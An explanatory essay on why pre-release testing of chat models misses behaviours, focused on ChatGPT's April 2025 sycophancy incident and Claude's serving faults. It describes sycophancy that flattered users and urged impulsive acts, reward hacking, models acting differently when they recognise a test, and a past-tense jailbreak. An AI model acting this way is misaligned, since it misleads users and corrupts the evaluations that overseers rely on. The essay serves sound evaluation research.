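# How AI developers work out why pre-release testing missed a behaviour

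## How AI models are tested before release and why tests miss behaviours

A chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude produces text in reply to text. Developers train it on examples and scores rather than programming its behaviour line by line, so they have to find out by trial how it behaves. Pre-release testing means all the checks they run before the model reaches the public, from exam-like question sets to small trials with real users. Sometimes a model still behaves in ways its developers did not expect from these checks, either after release or in use outside a planned test. The developer may then publish a post-mortem, which explains what went wrong, why, and what will change.

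In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research on advanced AI and its risks, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the mismatch between test results and real-world behaviour the "evaluation gap". Developers still have to work out what caused a particular miss, because different causes need different fixes. If the tests left a situation out, the developer should write new ones. If a tester saw the problem and the company released the model anyway, new tests may change nothing. Five explanations recur in these inquiries: a coverage gap, a distribution shift, an elicitation failure, a system change and an overruled warning. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how developers build a model and what they check.

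### How developers train a chat model

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This stage, called pretraining, teaches it language and a great deal of general knowledge, but the resulting model only continues text, so it makes a poor assistant. OpenAI described the next stages in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its post-mortem on an update that made its chatbot, ChatGPT, flatter users. The model learns to imitate ideal answers written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes responses to a prompt, the responses receive one or more scores, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

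A score used this way is called a reward signal. OpenAI combines several, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, liked by users and consistent with the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. The choice of signals and the weight given to each shape the final model's behaviour. Anthropic, which makes Claude, gives the same order of stages for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, with pretraining followed by "substantial post-training". Post-training is the general name for everything after pretraining.

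Every reward signal only approximates what the developer wants, so a model can sometimes earn a high score in ways the developer did not intend. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is one way training produces behaviour that nobody thought to test for.

Training also continues after release. OpenAI shipped five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after it entered ChatGPT, each with new post-training, so one product name can cover several different models. Staff often tested many small adjustments separately, merged them, and then evaluated the merged model. Users always interact with a model along with a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before the user's messages), any filters around it, and the software that runs it on the company's servers.

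### What developers check before release

The same post-mortem lists the checks that a ChatGPT update went through in 2025. OpenAI first scored each candidate model on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality, and treated the results as a proxy for usefulness. Staff with long experience of designing model behaviour also talked to each candidate to catch what automated tests miss. OpenAI informally called these conversations "vibe checks".

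OpenAI's safety tests could block a release. In 2025 they mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user and the model's answers in high-stakes conversations about subjects such as suicide or health. OpenAI also tested for invented facts and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to block releases. The most advanced models, and products with new risks, got further scrutiny, including red teaming, in which people try to make the model misbehave. The last check was a small A/B test, in which some users got the new version and others kept the old one. OpenAI compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

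Of these checks, only the A/B test observed the model in ordinary use, and it mostly measured whether people liked the answers. For most of the others, the prompts depended on what someone had decided to look for. Developers often skew this selection deliberately. In the 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, the document on the model's testing that accompanies its release, OpenAI explains that it built its tests of forbidden content around cases that existing models still handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Testing such cases is a sensible way to find faults and compare two models, but without further work the results are close to useless for predicting how often users will meet a fault.

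OpenAI has since added a check meant to predict how a new model will behave after release, described in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Staff take recent real conversations with identifying details removed, delete the old model's last reply, and have the new model write a replacement. Automated graders then count how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs, and OpenAI uses that count as its prediction.

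Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. In 13 cases, the real rate of a category of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those cases, compared with 7 for tests built from hard prompts. For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same was about as accurate overall as the simulation, largely because many rates had barely moved. The simulation is more useful than that assumption when rates change, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. OpenAI now publishes such forecasts beside the hard-prompt results in its GPT-5.6 card, and in September 2026 it reported a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks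 for GPT-6 Astra.

### Five explanations and what each predicts

A coverage gap exists when the tests did not include the situation, or included it but did not score the behaviour. Bengio and colleagues cite an example of each. Researchers got past models' safety training by putting harmful requests into the past tense, which a test set of present-tense requests would not include. In another study, models tuned to sound warm made errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories 10 to 30 percentage points more often, yet scored about as well on standard benchmarks as models without the fault. If a coverage gap is the cause, the old test results should contain no sign of the behaviour, and a new test of the missing situation, run on the unchanged model, should reveal it immediately.

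In a distribution shift, the tests included the situation that provokes the behaviour, but in a smaller proportion than in real use. The behaviour should then already appear in the test results, at the same rate within each situation as in real use, and have been missed only because that situation made up so little of the test set. Reweighting the existing results to match the proportions in real use should reproduce the real overall rate without new tests.

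An elicitation failure is harder to catch. The tests include the situation and score the behaviour, but the model shows the behaviour less in them than it does in real use. One possible reason is that the model recognises the test and behaves differently. Tests are easy to recognise. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each conventional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

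A test that models can recognise is a problem only if they behave differently because of it. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) provides some evidence that they do. The experimenters added one sentence announcing an alignment test, meaning a test of whether a model's conduct fits human intentions and values. The sentence changed judgements about war in systems from 13 developer families. For nine models, the number of civilian victims replaced the chance of success as the most important factor. But these models were told outright that they were being tested. A model that has to infer this from small clues might react less, and the paper recommends studies with subtler cues.

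Elicitation can also fail because of the tools or question format used in a test. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, has observed that models that fail a task without tools often succeed once testers give them a better set-up (cited in *Frontier Lag*, 2026). *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between question formats, such as multiple choice and free answers. If elicitation failed, the same model in the same situation should show more of the behaviour once researchers remove the signs of a test or restore the tools and format of real use.

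A system change is a difference in training, settings, instructions or serving software between the version the developer tested and the version users received. If a change caused the problem, complaints should begin when it went live, the version that passed the tests should still behave well on the inputs that now cause trouble, and undoing the change should end the problem. Some differences are deliberate. OpenAI runs its forbidden-content tests on the model without the surrounding safeguards to see what the model does unaided, so users might encounter less of the behaviour than the tests recorded.

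The remaining explanation is an overruled warning, in which somebody saw a sign of the behaviour before release but the developer did not act on it. For example, some expert testers felt that something was off about the ChatGPT update of April 2025 before it was released. Evidence of an overruled warning comes from pre-release records, such as a tester's note, an internal message or a result that somebody explained away. This explanation can apply alongside any of the other four, since a tester may notice by hand what the scored tests leave out. A post-mortem that finds a coverage gap has therefore not ruled out an overruled warning.

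### The arithmetic of a missed behaviour

A little arithmetic separates the explanations that concern the tests and the model. Divide everything people do with a model into situations. Each situation makes up some share of all use, *w*, and within it the behaviour occurs at some rate, *r*. Testing has the same structure: each situation makes up a share of the tests, *v*, and the behaviour occurs there at a rate under test, *s*. Adding up over all situations gives two totals:

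rate in use = sum of *w* × *r*

test estimate = sum of *v* × *s*

The estimate is right if *v* equals *w* and *s* equals *r* in every situation. In a coverage gap, *v* is zero for a situation that arises in real use, or nobody recorded *s*. In a distribution shift, *v* differs from *w*. In an elicitation failure, *s* is lower than *r* for the same system. After a system change, *s* and *r* differ because they belong to different systems. When a warning is overruled, the error is in the decision, not in *v* or *s*.

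Conversation length is a realistic example. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken as a conversation grows. The model may point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer its training should have prevented. The figures below are invented.

| | Short chats | Long chats |
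|---|---|---|
| Share of use (*w*) | 80% | 20% |
| Rate in use (*r*) | 0.1% | 5% |
| Share of tests (*v*) | 99% | 1% |
| Rate under test (*s*), case A | 0.1% | 5% |
| Rate under test (*s*), case B | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The rate in use is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 5%, or 1.08%. In case A the tests give 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5%, or 0.149%, so users meet the behaviour about seven times as often as the developer expected. Reweighting the same test results to 80% short chats and 20% long ones raises the estimate to 1.08%, which matches the rate in use. The error therefore came from the proportions, and the tests had measured each kind of chat correctly.

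Case B has almost the same overall rates as Case A, with misbehaviour in 0.104% of chats in testing and 1.08% in use. But reweighting raises the test estimate only to 0.18%. The remaining gap of 0.9 percentage points arises because the model misbehaved in long chats one-tenth as often in testing as in use. Reweighting can't correct for this because it changes only the proportions of long and short chats, not the rate of misbehaviour measured within each group.

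Both cases follow the general rule that the gap between use and tests equals the sum of (*w* − *v*) × *s* plus the sum of *w* × (*r* − *s*). The first sum is the part that the proportions explain, and the second is the part that arises within situations. In case B, they are 0.076 and 0.9 percentage points respectively.

Statisticians use the same split for other kinds of predictive model. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) start from this split, then look for subgroups in which a model's performance has fallen, because an average can conceal them. They imagine a program that predicts which patients will return to hospital, with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another. The overall difference is trivial, but the drop within one group of patients could be large enough to do harm. Similarly, a test estimate that matches the rate in use is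 only weak evidence that the test was accurate, because an error in the proportions of situations and an error within a situation can cancel out.

The split has limits in practice. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023), which proposes an earlier method of the same family, points out that a comparison is possible only on cases common to both sides. If the tests contained no long chats, there is no *s* to reweight, and the developer has to collect new data. Having only a few long chats is not much better. In case A, only 30 of the 3,000 test conversations would be long. At a rate of 5%, one or two of those would be expected to show the behaviour, and about one time in five none would. Reweighting would then multiply zero by twenty, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the proportions had nothing to do with why testing missed the behaviour.

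The diagnosis also depends on how the chats are divided into situations. Suppose the long chats in the test set were mostly about programming, while those in real use were mostly about personal crises. Case B would then appear even if the model behaved identically under test and in use, because the mix of subjects within the category "long" had changed. An investigator who divided the chats only by length might well call this an elicitation failure, while one who also divided them by subject would call it a distribution shift. I know of no rule for deciding when the division is fine enough.

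A developer can distinguish an elicitation failure from a system change by rerunning the old tests on the exact system that users have, with its current instructions and serving software. Arithmetic alone can't distinguish them, because both appear as a difference between *s* and *r*. If the behaviour now appears in the tests, the system changed. If the tests still don't show the behaviour while users continue to encounter it, the tests are failing to elicit it.

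Williams and colleagues separated the error in their own forecasts into two sources, the simulated setting and the mix of conversations. They first replayed GPT-5.4's real conversations through GPT-5.4 itself. This kept the model and the mix the same, so any remaining error had to come from differences between the simulated setting and the real one. People use a new model differently, so the researchers then replayed the previous model's conversations through GPT-5.4 to measure how much error the older mix added. For the largest errors, the setting mattered more than the mix. The worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21. If the simulated setting had matched the real one exactly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated their test replies and the software that serves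 real users.

### Rare behaviours

Even when *v* and *s* are both correct, a test can miss a behaviour because it has too few prompts. If a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 chats, a test of 3,000 prompts that perfectly mirror real use has about a 97% chance (0.99999^3,000) of missing it. A service that handles 10 million chats a day would produce about 100 cases daily.

If a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 prompts, the developer would need to test about 300,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing even one case. If a test of 3,000 prompts finds no cases, the developer can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above roughly one in 1,000. At that rate, a model that receives 10 million prompts a day would show the behaviour 10,000 times a day. The first reports of a rare behaviour after release are therefore weak evidence about how well the tests were designed. Investigators have to determine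 whether tests of that size could have found it.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use receive billions a day. A model's replies vary between attempts, so a prompt that drew a harmless answer once may draw a harmful one in, for example, one attempt out of 500. The researchers estimate this probability for each test prompt, then extrapolate from the ten highest values to far larger numbers of prompts. When they used a sample of 900 prompts to forecast the risk of misuse over 90,000, 86% of their forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value. These forecasts are rough, but much more useful than knowing only that no harmful answer appeared in testing. The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, so it offers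 no protection if that distribution shifts.

Even very large samples can miss rare behaviours. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 samples of GPT-5.4's real traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their search would reliably notice a new kind only if it occurred at least ten times, and they wanted no more than a 5% chance of overlooking any of up to ten such kinds. They could therefore rule out only behaviours more common than about 0.003%, or one in 35,000. At 10 million chats a day, a behaviour slightly rarer than that would still occur nearly 300 times a day. OpenAI does not expect the pre-release simulation to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a run of a million.

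The rate in use that an inquiry tries to explain is an estimate, and at such low rates the grader's mistakes can distort it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* notes that when events are extremely rare, small differences in how they are measured can change the reported numbers a great deal. For example, if a behaviour occurs in one chat in 100,000 and the grader wrongly flags one harmless chat in 10,000, it will report about ten false cases for every true one.

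### Why election polls are a useful comparison

Pollsters have worked on a similar problem for much longer than AI developers. They estimate how the electorate will vote from a sample, and they routinely use weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population. Reweighting short and long chats works the same way. A poll can still be wrong if it leaves out some kinds of voter or includes them in the wrong proportion. People can also tell an interviewer one thing while intending another, or change their minds before they vote.

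Pollsters can check their estimates against the election result, an independent answer of a kind that AI developers mostly lack. Investigators can measure the polling error directly from that result, without relying on a grader. The inquiries into the British polls of 2015 and the American polls of 2016 to 2024 could therefore test popular explanations against the outcome and reject some that had sounded convincing.

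## ChatGPT's excessive flattery in April 2025: a missing test or an overruled warning

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and all users had it by the next day. The new version flattered people. OpenAI said it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means telling people what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that when a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

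OpenAI watched the complaints and its own usage data over the weekend. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt, which was quick because it needed no retraining. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### OpenAI's two explanations

Within days, OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and neglected how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let more users try models before release. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called the post "relatively thin". The post gave a reason why the model flattered people but not why OpenAI had released it, and it did not mention what the tests had found or whether any tester had objected.

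In its fuller account of 2 May, OpenAI described the change in training in more detail, went through its release checks, and admitted that none of them tracked sycophancy. It also disclosed something the first post had left out, that some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model was slightly off. OpenAI had considered holding the update back because of their concerns but decided to go ahead, which it now said was the wrong decision.

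### The proposed cause in training

OpenAI's April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user between conversations) and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people also tend to approve of replies that agree with them, so the signal can reward agreement. OpenAI believed that its primary reward signal had been limiting sycophancy, and that the changes together weakened that signal's influence. Training then moved the model towards replies that pleased people.

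Changes that are harmless alone could be harmful together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply to the cereal idea 0.2 points above a flattering one, each of two new signals scores the flattering reply 0.4 points higher, and training favours the reply with the higher weighted total. If OpenAI adds one new signal with a weight of 20%, the candid reply still leads, by 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. If it adds both at that weight, the primary signal's weight falls to 60% and the flattering reply leads, because 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.4 = −0.04. The real case may not have worked this way. OpenAI named only one new reward signal, and memory or fresher data would have had to contribute in a way other than adding a reward signal.

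OpenAI called this an "early assessment" and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". It said it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI could test the explanation with an ablation, which would mean retraining the model with one change left out at a time and measuring the flattery in each version. Neither of its two accounts reports such an experiment, and neither does the passage on sycophancy in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which discusses the incident three months later. Leaving out one change at a time could mislead if the changes caused the flattery only in combination. In the invented example, removing either new signal would stop the flattery, and an investigator might conclude that each was the sole cause. Three changes have eight possible combinations, so a full answer could require eight training runs.

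Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a more definite finding, that teams at OpenAI examined the update's components after the decision to withdraw it and found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This agrees with OpenAI's first explanation. But the reporters do not describe how the teams established it, and OpenAI's account of 2 May still blamed several changes.

The public evidence doesn't show that the combination of changes was to blame. Each change had reportedly looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery, so it must have judged the changes by other measures. A change that made the model more flattering could have passed those measures on its own, and could even have scored better if users enjoyed the flattery.

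The rollback doesn't show which part of the update caused the flattery either, because it removed every change at once and OpenAI had also adjusted the system prompt of the version that stayed in use. If the flattery fell afterwards, that would be good evidence only against the update as a whole.

The restored version, which dated from late March, was also too flattering. OpenAI staff called it GG and the withdrawn version HH. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. In March, Altman had already received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Because users had met the flattery by then, a reward signal introduced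 in the April update can explain only why it got worse that month.

Outside researchers can't run the missing experiment, because OpenAI has not released GPT-4o or its checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). They can do something similar with open models. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures sycophancy in every released checkpoint of several open models. The test consists of asking each checkpoint mathematical and medical questions, objecting to its answers, and recording whether it gives in. The results show at which stage of training the sycophancy appears, which an investigator might otherwise assume came from user preferences. Comparable measurements of GPT-4o, trained with and without the thumbs signal, would have helped considerably to confirm or refute OpenAI's explanation.

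### Whether a flattery test would have caught it

OpenAI could be wrong about the thumbs ratings' role in training and still be right that it missed the flattery because it lacked a test. Its staff were researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the release process. This appears to be a gap in test coverage, and an odd one, because the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that a researcher had described the risk in 2021 and that Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

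Still, the lack of a sycophancy test does not prove that one would have caught the problem. Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (8 May 2025) that OpenAI should certainly have had such tests, but he questioned what they would have shown. He tried tests of this kind on ChatGPT after the rollback and concluded that the problem was "far from fixed", and that OpenAI might even have "over-corrected".

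The two conclusions are compatible. A model can flatter on some prompts and be needlessly disagreeable on others, and an average over both might look healthy. Tangermann, who reported Adler's conclusions, found ChatGPT similarly erratic in *What Happens If You Tell ChatGPT You’re Quitting Your Job*. It enthusiastically praised a plan to peel other people's oranges for money, and congratulated its supposed inventor on quitting a job to pursue it. But when given a scheme in which people would post the contents of their piggy banks to a central office to be shared out, it warned that postage could cost more than the coins were worth. A few prompts from one journalist can't establish how often ChatGPT flatters, but they suggest that a flattery test made up of a few bad business ideas could pass or fail the same model depending on which ideas its author picked.

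A test also has to distinguish flattery from deserved praise. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) does this with a method from an existing benchmark called ELEPHANT. The test uses posts from an internet forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers pair a post by someone the forum cleared with a version of the same conflict told by the person at fault. A model that tells both people they weren't in the wrong has contradicted itself, so nobody has to judge whether its tone was too warm.

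The same study finds that sycophancy differs between answers given through the chat window and answers given through the API, the connection that programmers use. Outside testers often work through the API because it is easier to automate, so their results may not describe what people see in ChatGPT itself.

The most useful evidence that a flattery test can work comes from GPT-5, OpenAI's next major model. For the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, OpenAI scored models on a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could draw a bad response. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, a drop of 64% on a scale where lower is better. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common with the fast version than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. The fixed test and the live measurement showed similar drops, as one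 would expect if OpenAI missed the problem in April because it lacked a test, not because the model behaved better when tested.

I would not put too much weight on this agreement, because OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training GPT-5. The model may have learned to please a particular kind of grader, and if similar graders scored the live conversations, they could miss the same sycophancy. The comparison was also with the most recent GPT-4o. The card doesn't give scores on the new test for the withdrawn version or the version before it, and OpenAI would have to publish both to show that the test would have caught the April update.

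### An A/B test that flattery could win

OpenAI did test the flattering model on ordinary users in one of its checks. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe how engineers made many candidate versions for the April update, kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety, and tried those on some users. Users preferred the replies from one version, called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees.

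The flattery very probably appeared in the A/B test, but nobody scored it. OpenAI conceded that the test lacked the right signals to measure sycophancy. The measures it did have favoured flattery, since users who enjoy being flattered will rate it highly and return for more. Testing more people with the same measures would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

The choice between candidate models may also have increased the flattery, a possibility that neither of OpenAI's accounts discusses. If the candidates differed in how much they flattered, picking the one users liked best would have tended to select a more flattering one. User approval would then have counted twice, first as a reward signal in training and again in the choice between finished models. An ablation of the training changes would miss this second effect. To detect it, OpenAI would have to compare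 HH's flattery with that of the candidates it rejected.

Trial users liked a model that the public mocked within days, which could have several explanations. The trial may have included too few of the people who later complained, which would be a distribution shift. Even with a representative trial, the average rating could have stayed high while many people disliked the update. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so if only 1% of them disliked it, that made five million people, enough to produce widespread complaints. Or users may have enjoyed the praise at first and found it grating by the tenth reply, which would fit OpenAI's remark about short-term feedback. Ratings broken down by how long each person had used the new version could separate these explanations, but OpenAI has not included any in its accounts.

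### What the testers had noticed

OpenAI and the New York Times agree that some human testers were uneasy before the release and that the release went ahead. The overruled warning is the best-established part of the story because OpenAI has admitted it.

OpenAI's account and Hill and Valentino-DeVries's reporting differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" during hands-on testing, though some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and others felt that the model was slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a clearer warning from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member told them that the team had found HH too eager to keep a conversation going and to validate the user with over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

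If people on Slack discussed the fault by name before the launch, OpenAI already had a correct diagnosis, whereas a vague feeling that something was wrong would have given a manager little to act on. Both versions could perhaps be true, if the Slack discussion wasn't part of the formal hands-on testing, or if someone summarised it as "tone and style" for the people making the decision. Dated messages from the channel would settle the question, but nobody has published them. Until someone does, I'd say that there was certainly a warning but that its clarity is disputed.

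Outside commentators mostly focused on the decision to launch. *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets* (2025), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, stresses that concerns about behaviour and personality could not block a launch the way tests for catastrophic risks could. The testers' unease was therefore an opinion to weigh against encouraging numbers.

The decision to launch can be partly defended. Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, observes that odd models are common and that it can be very hard to tell what is wrong with one. A tester may wonder whether the fault is real or imagined. How much a warning is worth also depends on how often testers give one. Their unease about the last of the five major updates to GPT-4o should have counted for a great deal if they had felt it only that once, but for very little if they had felt it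 about all five. OpenAI has not said how often testers felt uneasy, and without that figure it is easy to overrate the warning in hindsight.

### Why the two diagnoses need different remedies

OpenAI said it was adding the missing sycophancy tests to its release process. But even with such a test in April 2025, the decision-makers might well have launched anyway if it had no more power to block a release than OpenAI's tests for invented facts and deception had. They would have weighed a poor flattery score against good results in the A/B test and most other checks.

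If the trouble was an overruled warning, the developer has to change how it makes release decisions. OpenAI also promised to treat personality and other behavioural problems as reasons to block a release, even on qualitative evidence and even when the A/B test looks good. It planned an optional "alpha" phase too, in which volunteers would try some models and comment before the launch. A rule that lets such evidence block a release can catch faults for which nobody has written a test, and the next surprise will probably be one of those. Unlike a new test, the rule will sometimes hold back a good model because a few people dislike its manner.

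Each remedy covers a weakness in the other. Testers who can block a release will use that power more sensibly if they can measure a suspected problem within a day or two. A flattery test won't protect users if OpenAI can disregard the result because the number of daily users rose. OpenAI was right to promise both remedies, though outsiders can easily check only the first promise.

### Long conversations as a separate explanation

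In August 2025 OpenAI offered another explanation for harmful replies, that safeguards can degrade in long conversations. People sometimes confuse this with the April incident. The statement came after the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had talked with ChatGPT about suicide and who died in April, sued the company. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the chatbot had periodically suggested a crisis hotline but had also discouraged Raine from confiding in his family.

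A claim of degradation is about the model, whereas a claim of distribution shift is about the tests, and either can be true without the other. Degradation can explain why ChatGPT gave a bad answer, but to explain why OpenAI did not expect one, an investigator also needs to know what the tests contained.

OpenAI's statement gives no failure rates by conversation length, so it is hard to judge how strong the effect is. Another possible explanation is that people who talk to a chatbot for hours may be in deeper trouble than other users and ask harder questions. Long conversations would then go wrong more often even if the safeguards did not weaken. A study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed another 981 for a month, found the worst mental and social outcomes among those who used ChatGPT most, which fits either explanation.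 A better experiment would place the same message at the start of one conversation and at the end of a long one, and compare the replies.

Long conversations do not explain the April flattery, because users complained about it right away and the model could praise an absurd business idea in a single reply. But the flattery and the problems with long conversations may well have made each other worse for someone who spent many hours with a model that agreed with everything.

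OpenAI has since changed how it tests long conversations. Its 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model in ChatGPT, describes tests that score every reply in a conversation with a simulated user, who responds to what the model writes. The older tests replayed a fixed conversation and scored only the final reply, so they could not show a bad answer drawing the user further in. OpenAI publishes the share of the model's messages that comply with policy, so a model that gave one dangerous answer in every 50-reply conversation would still score 98%. On this measure, GPT-5.5 Instant did about the same as GPT-5.3 Instant.

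In May 2026 OpenAI also reported that it had tried giving ChatGPT short summaries of earlier context relevant to safety, to help it recognise risks that become clear only over time. Safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. The result suggests that some failures occur because the model does not connect a message with earlier warning signs, a more specific diagnosis than "degradation".

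### Checks for flattery in 2026

The GPT-5 card of August 2025 has a separate section on sycophancy, with the fixed test and the live measurement, so by then OpenAI had built the test it lacked in April. The section does not state a score at which the company would hold back a model. In October 2025 OpenAI added test sets for mental health and for emotional reliance, meaning an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. These topics are closely related to flattery, but a model can flatter users, for example by praising a bad business plan, without making them dependent on it.

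Later documents leave it unclear whether OpenAI still tests for sycophancy. The safety chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has headings for forbidden content, images, accidental destruction of data and asking users for confirmation, but none for sycophancy. OpenAI may run the test on every model and publish the result elsewhere or not at all, so the missing heading is weak evidence that it stopped. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it internally, and that this evaluation could block its use. The testers lacked that kind of authority in April 2025, but OpenAI presented the evaluation as one of its precautions for a model able to find and exploit security flaws, which is a very different problem from excessive praise.

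Some users were still complaining about flattery that month. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* compared their complaints with five tests by its own reporter, which "told a different story". Even if ChatGPT had shown no flattery in any of the five tests, and the tests were a fair sample of ordinary use, the upper limit on its flattery rate would still be about 45%, at 95% confidence.

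## Complaints that Claude had got worse, 2025 and 2026: faults outside the model

The flattery of April 2025 came with a newly trained version of GPT-4o, so OpenAI knew which release to suspect. Users also complain that a model has got worse when its developer has not retrained it. Anthropic faced two waves of these complaints about Claude, in the late summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, and traced each wave to three faults in the software around the model. Many users suspected that the company had deliberately weakened Claude to save computing power.

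### Some history: the dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

By the summer of 2023, many ChatGPT users were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse since its release in March, which OpenAI denied. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) seemed to prove the users right in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They put the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4, both of which OpenAI still offered to programmers. The March version correctly identified whether a number was prime for 97.6% of 500 numbers, and the June version for 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without changes fell from 52% to 10%.

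Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), of Princeton University, objected that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always said "yes" would have scored 100%. In Normal Tech's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, they reported testing 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and finding that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". On this view, GPT-4 had switched from one default guess to the other. The coding result had a similar weakness, because the June version put formatting marks around its programs and the study counted any program with extra text as a failure without checking whether the code was right.

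Chen and colleagues later revised the study, adding 500 composite numbers to the test. On this larger test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. They also stripped the extra text from the programs GPT-4 wrote. The share that passed then rose from 52% in March to 70% in June, so the newer version was better at coding on this measure.

The two sides still disagree about the numbers, since 84% is much better than guessing. Most of the disagreement probably comes from their choice of composites. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and excluded any with a factor below 30, which leaves only about one composite in twenty in the range they used. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites, many of which are even or end in 5, and the March version could recognise those. If it still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have got about 70% of this easier set of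 composites right to score 84%.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between a model's capability, which is what it can do given a suitable prompt, and its behaviour, which is what it does with a particular prompt. Further training can easily change behaviour while leaving capability intact. In June GPT-4 had stopped working through the number problems step by step, although it was prompted to, and its average reply had shrunk from 638 characters to about 4. Its answers had changed, but to show that it had lost the ability, researchers would have had to try many other prompts and find that none worked. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the distinction is little comfort to someone whose software has stopped working.

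Chen and colleagues could compare two frozen versions of GPT-4. But in Anthropic's cases the model had not changed, so a comparison would have found a difference only if the tests were run through the faulty software.

### Three faults in the serving software in 2025

Anthropic published *A postmortem of three recent issues* on 17 September 2025, six weeks after the earliest fault began. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and each kind needs its own software. Customers can use Claude through Anthropic's services or through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms.

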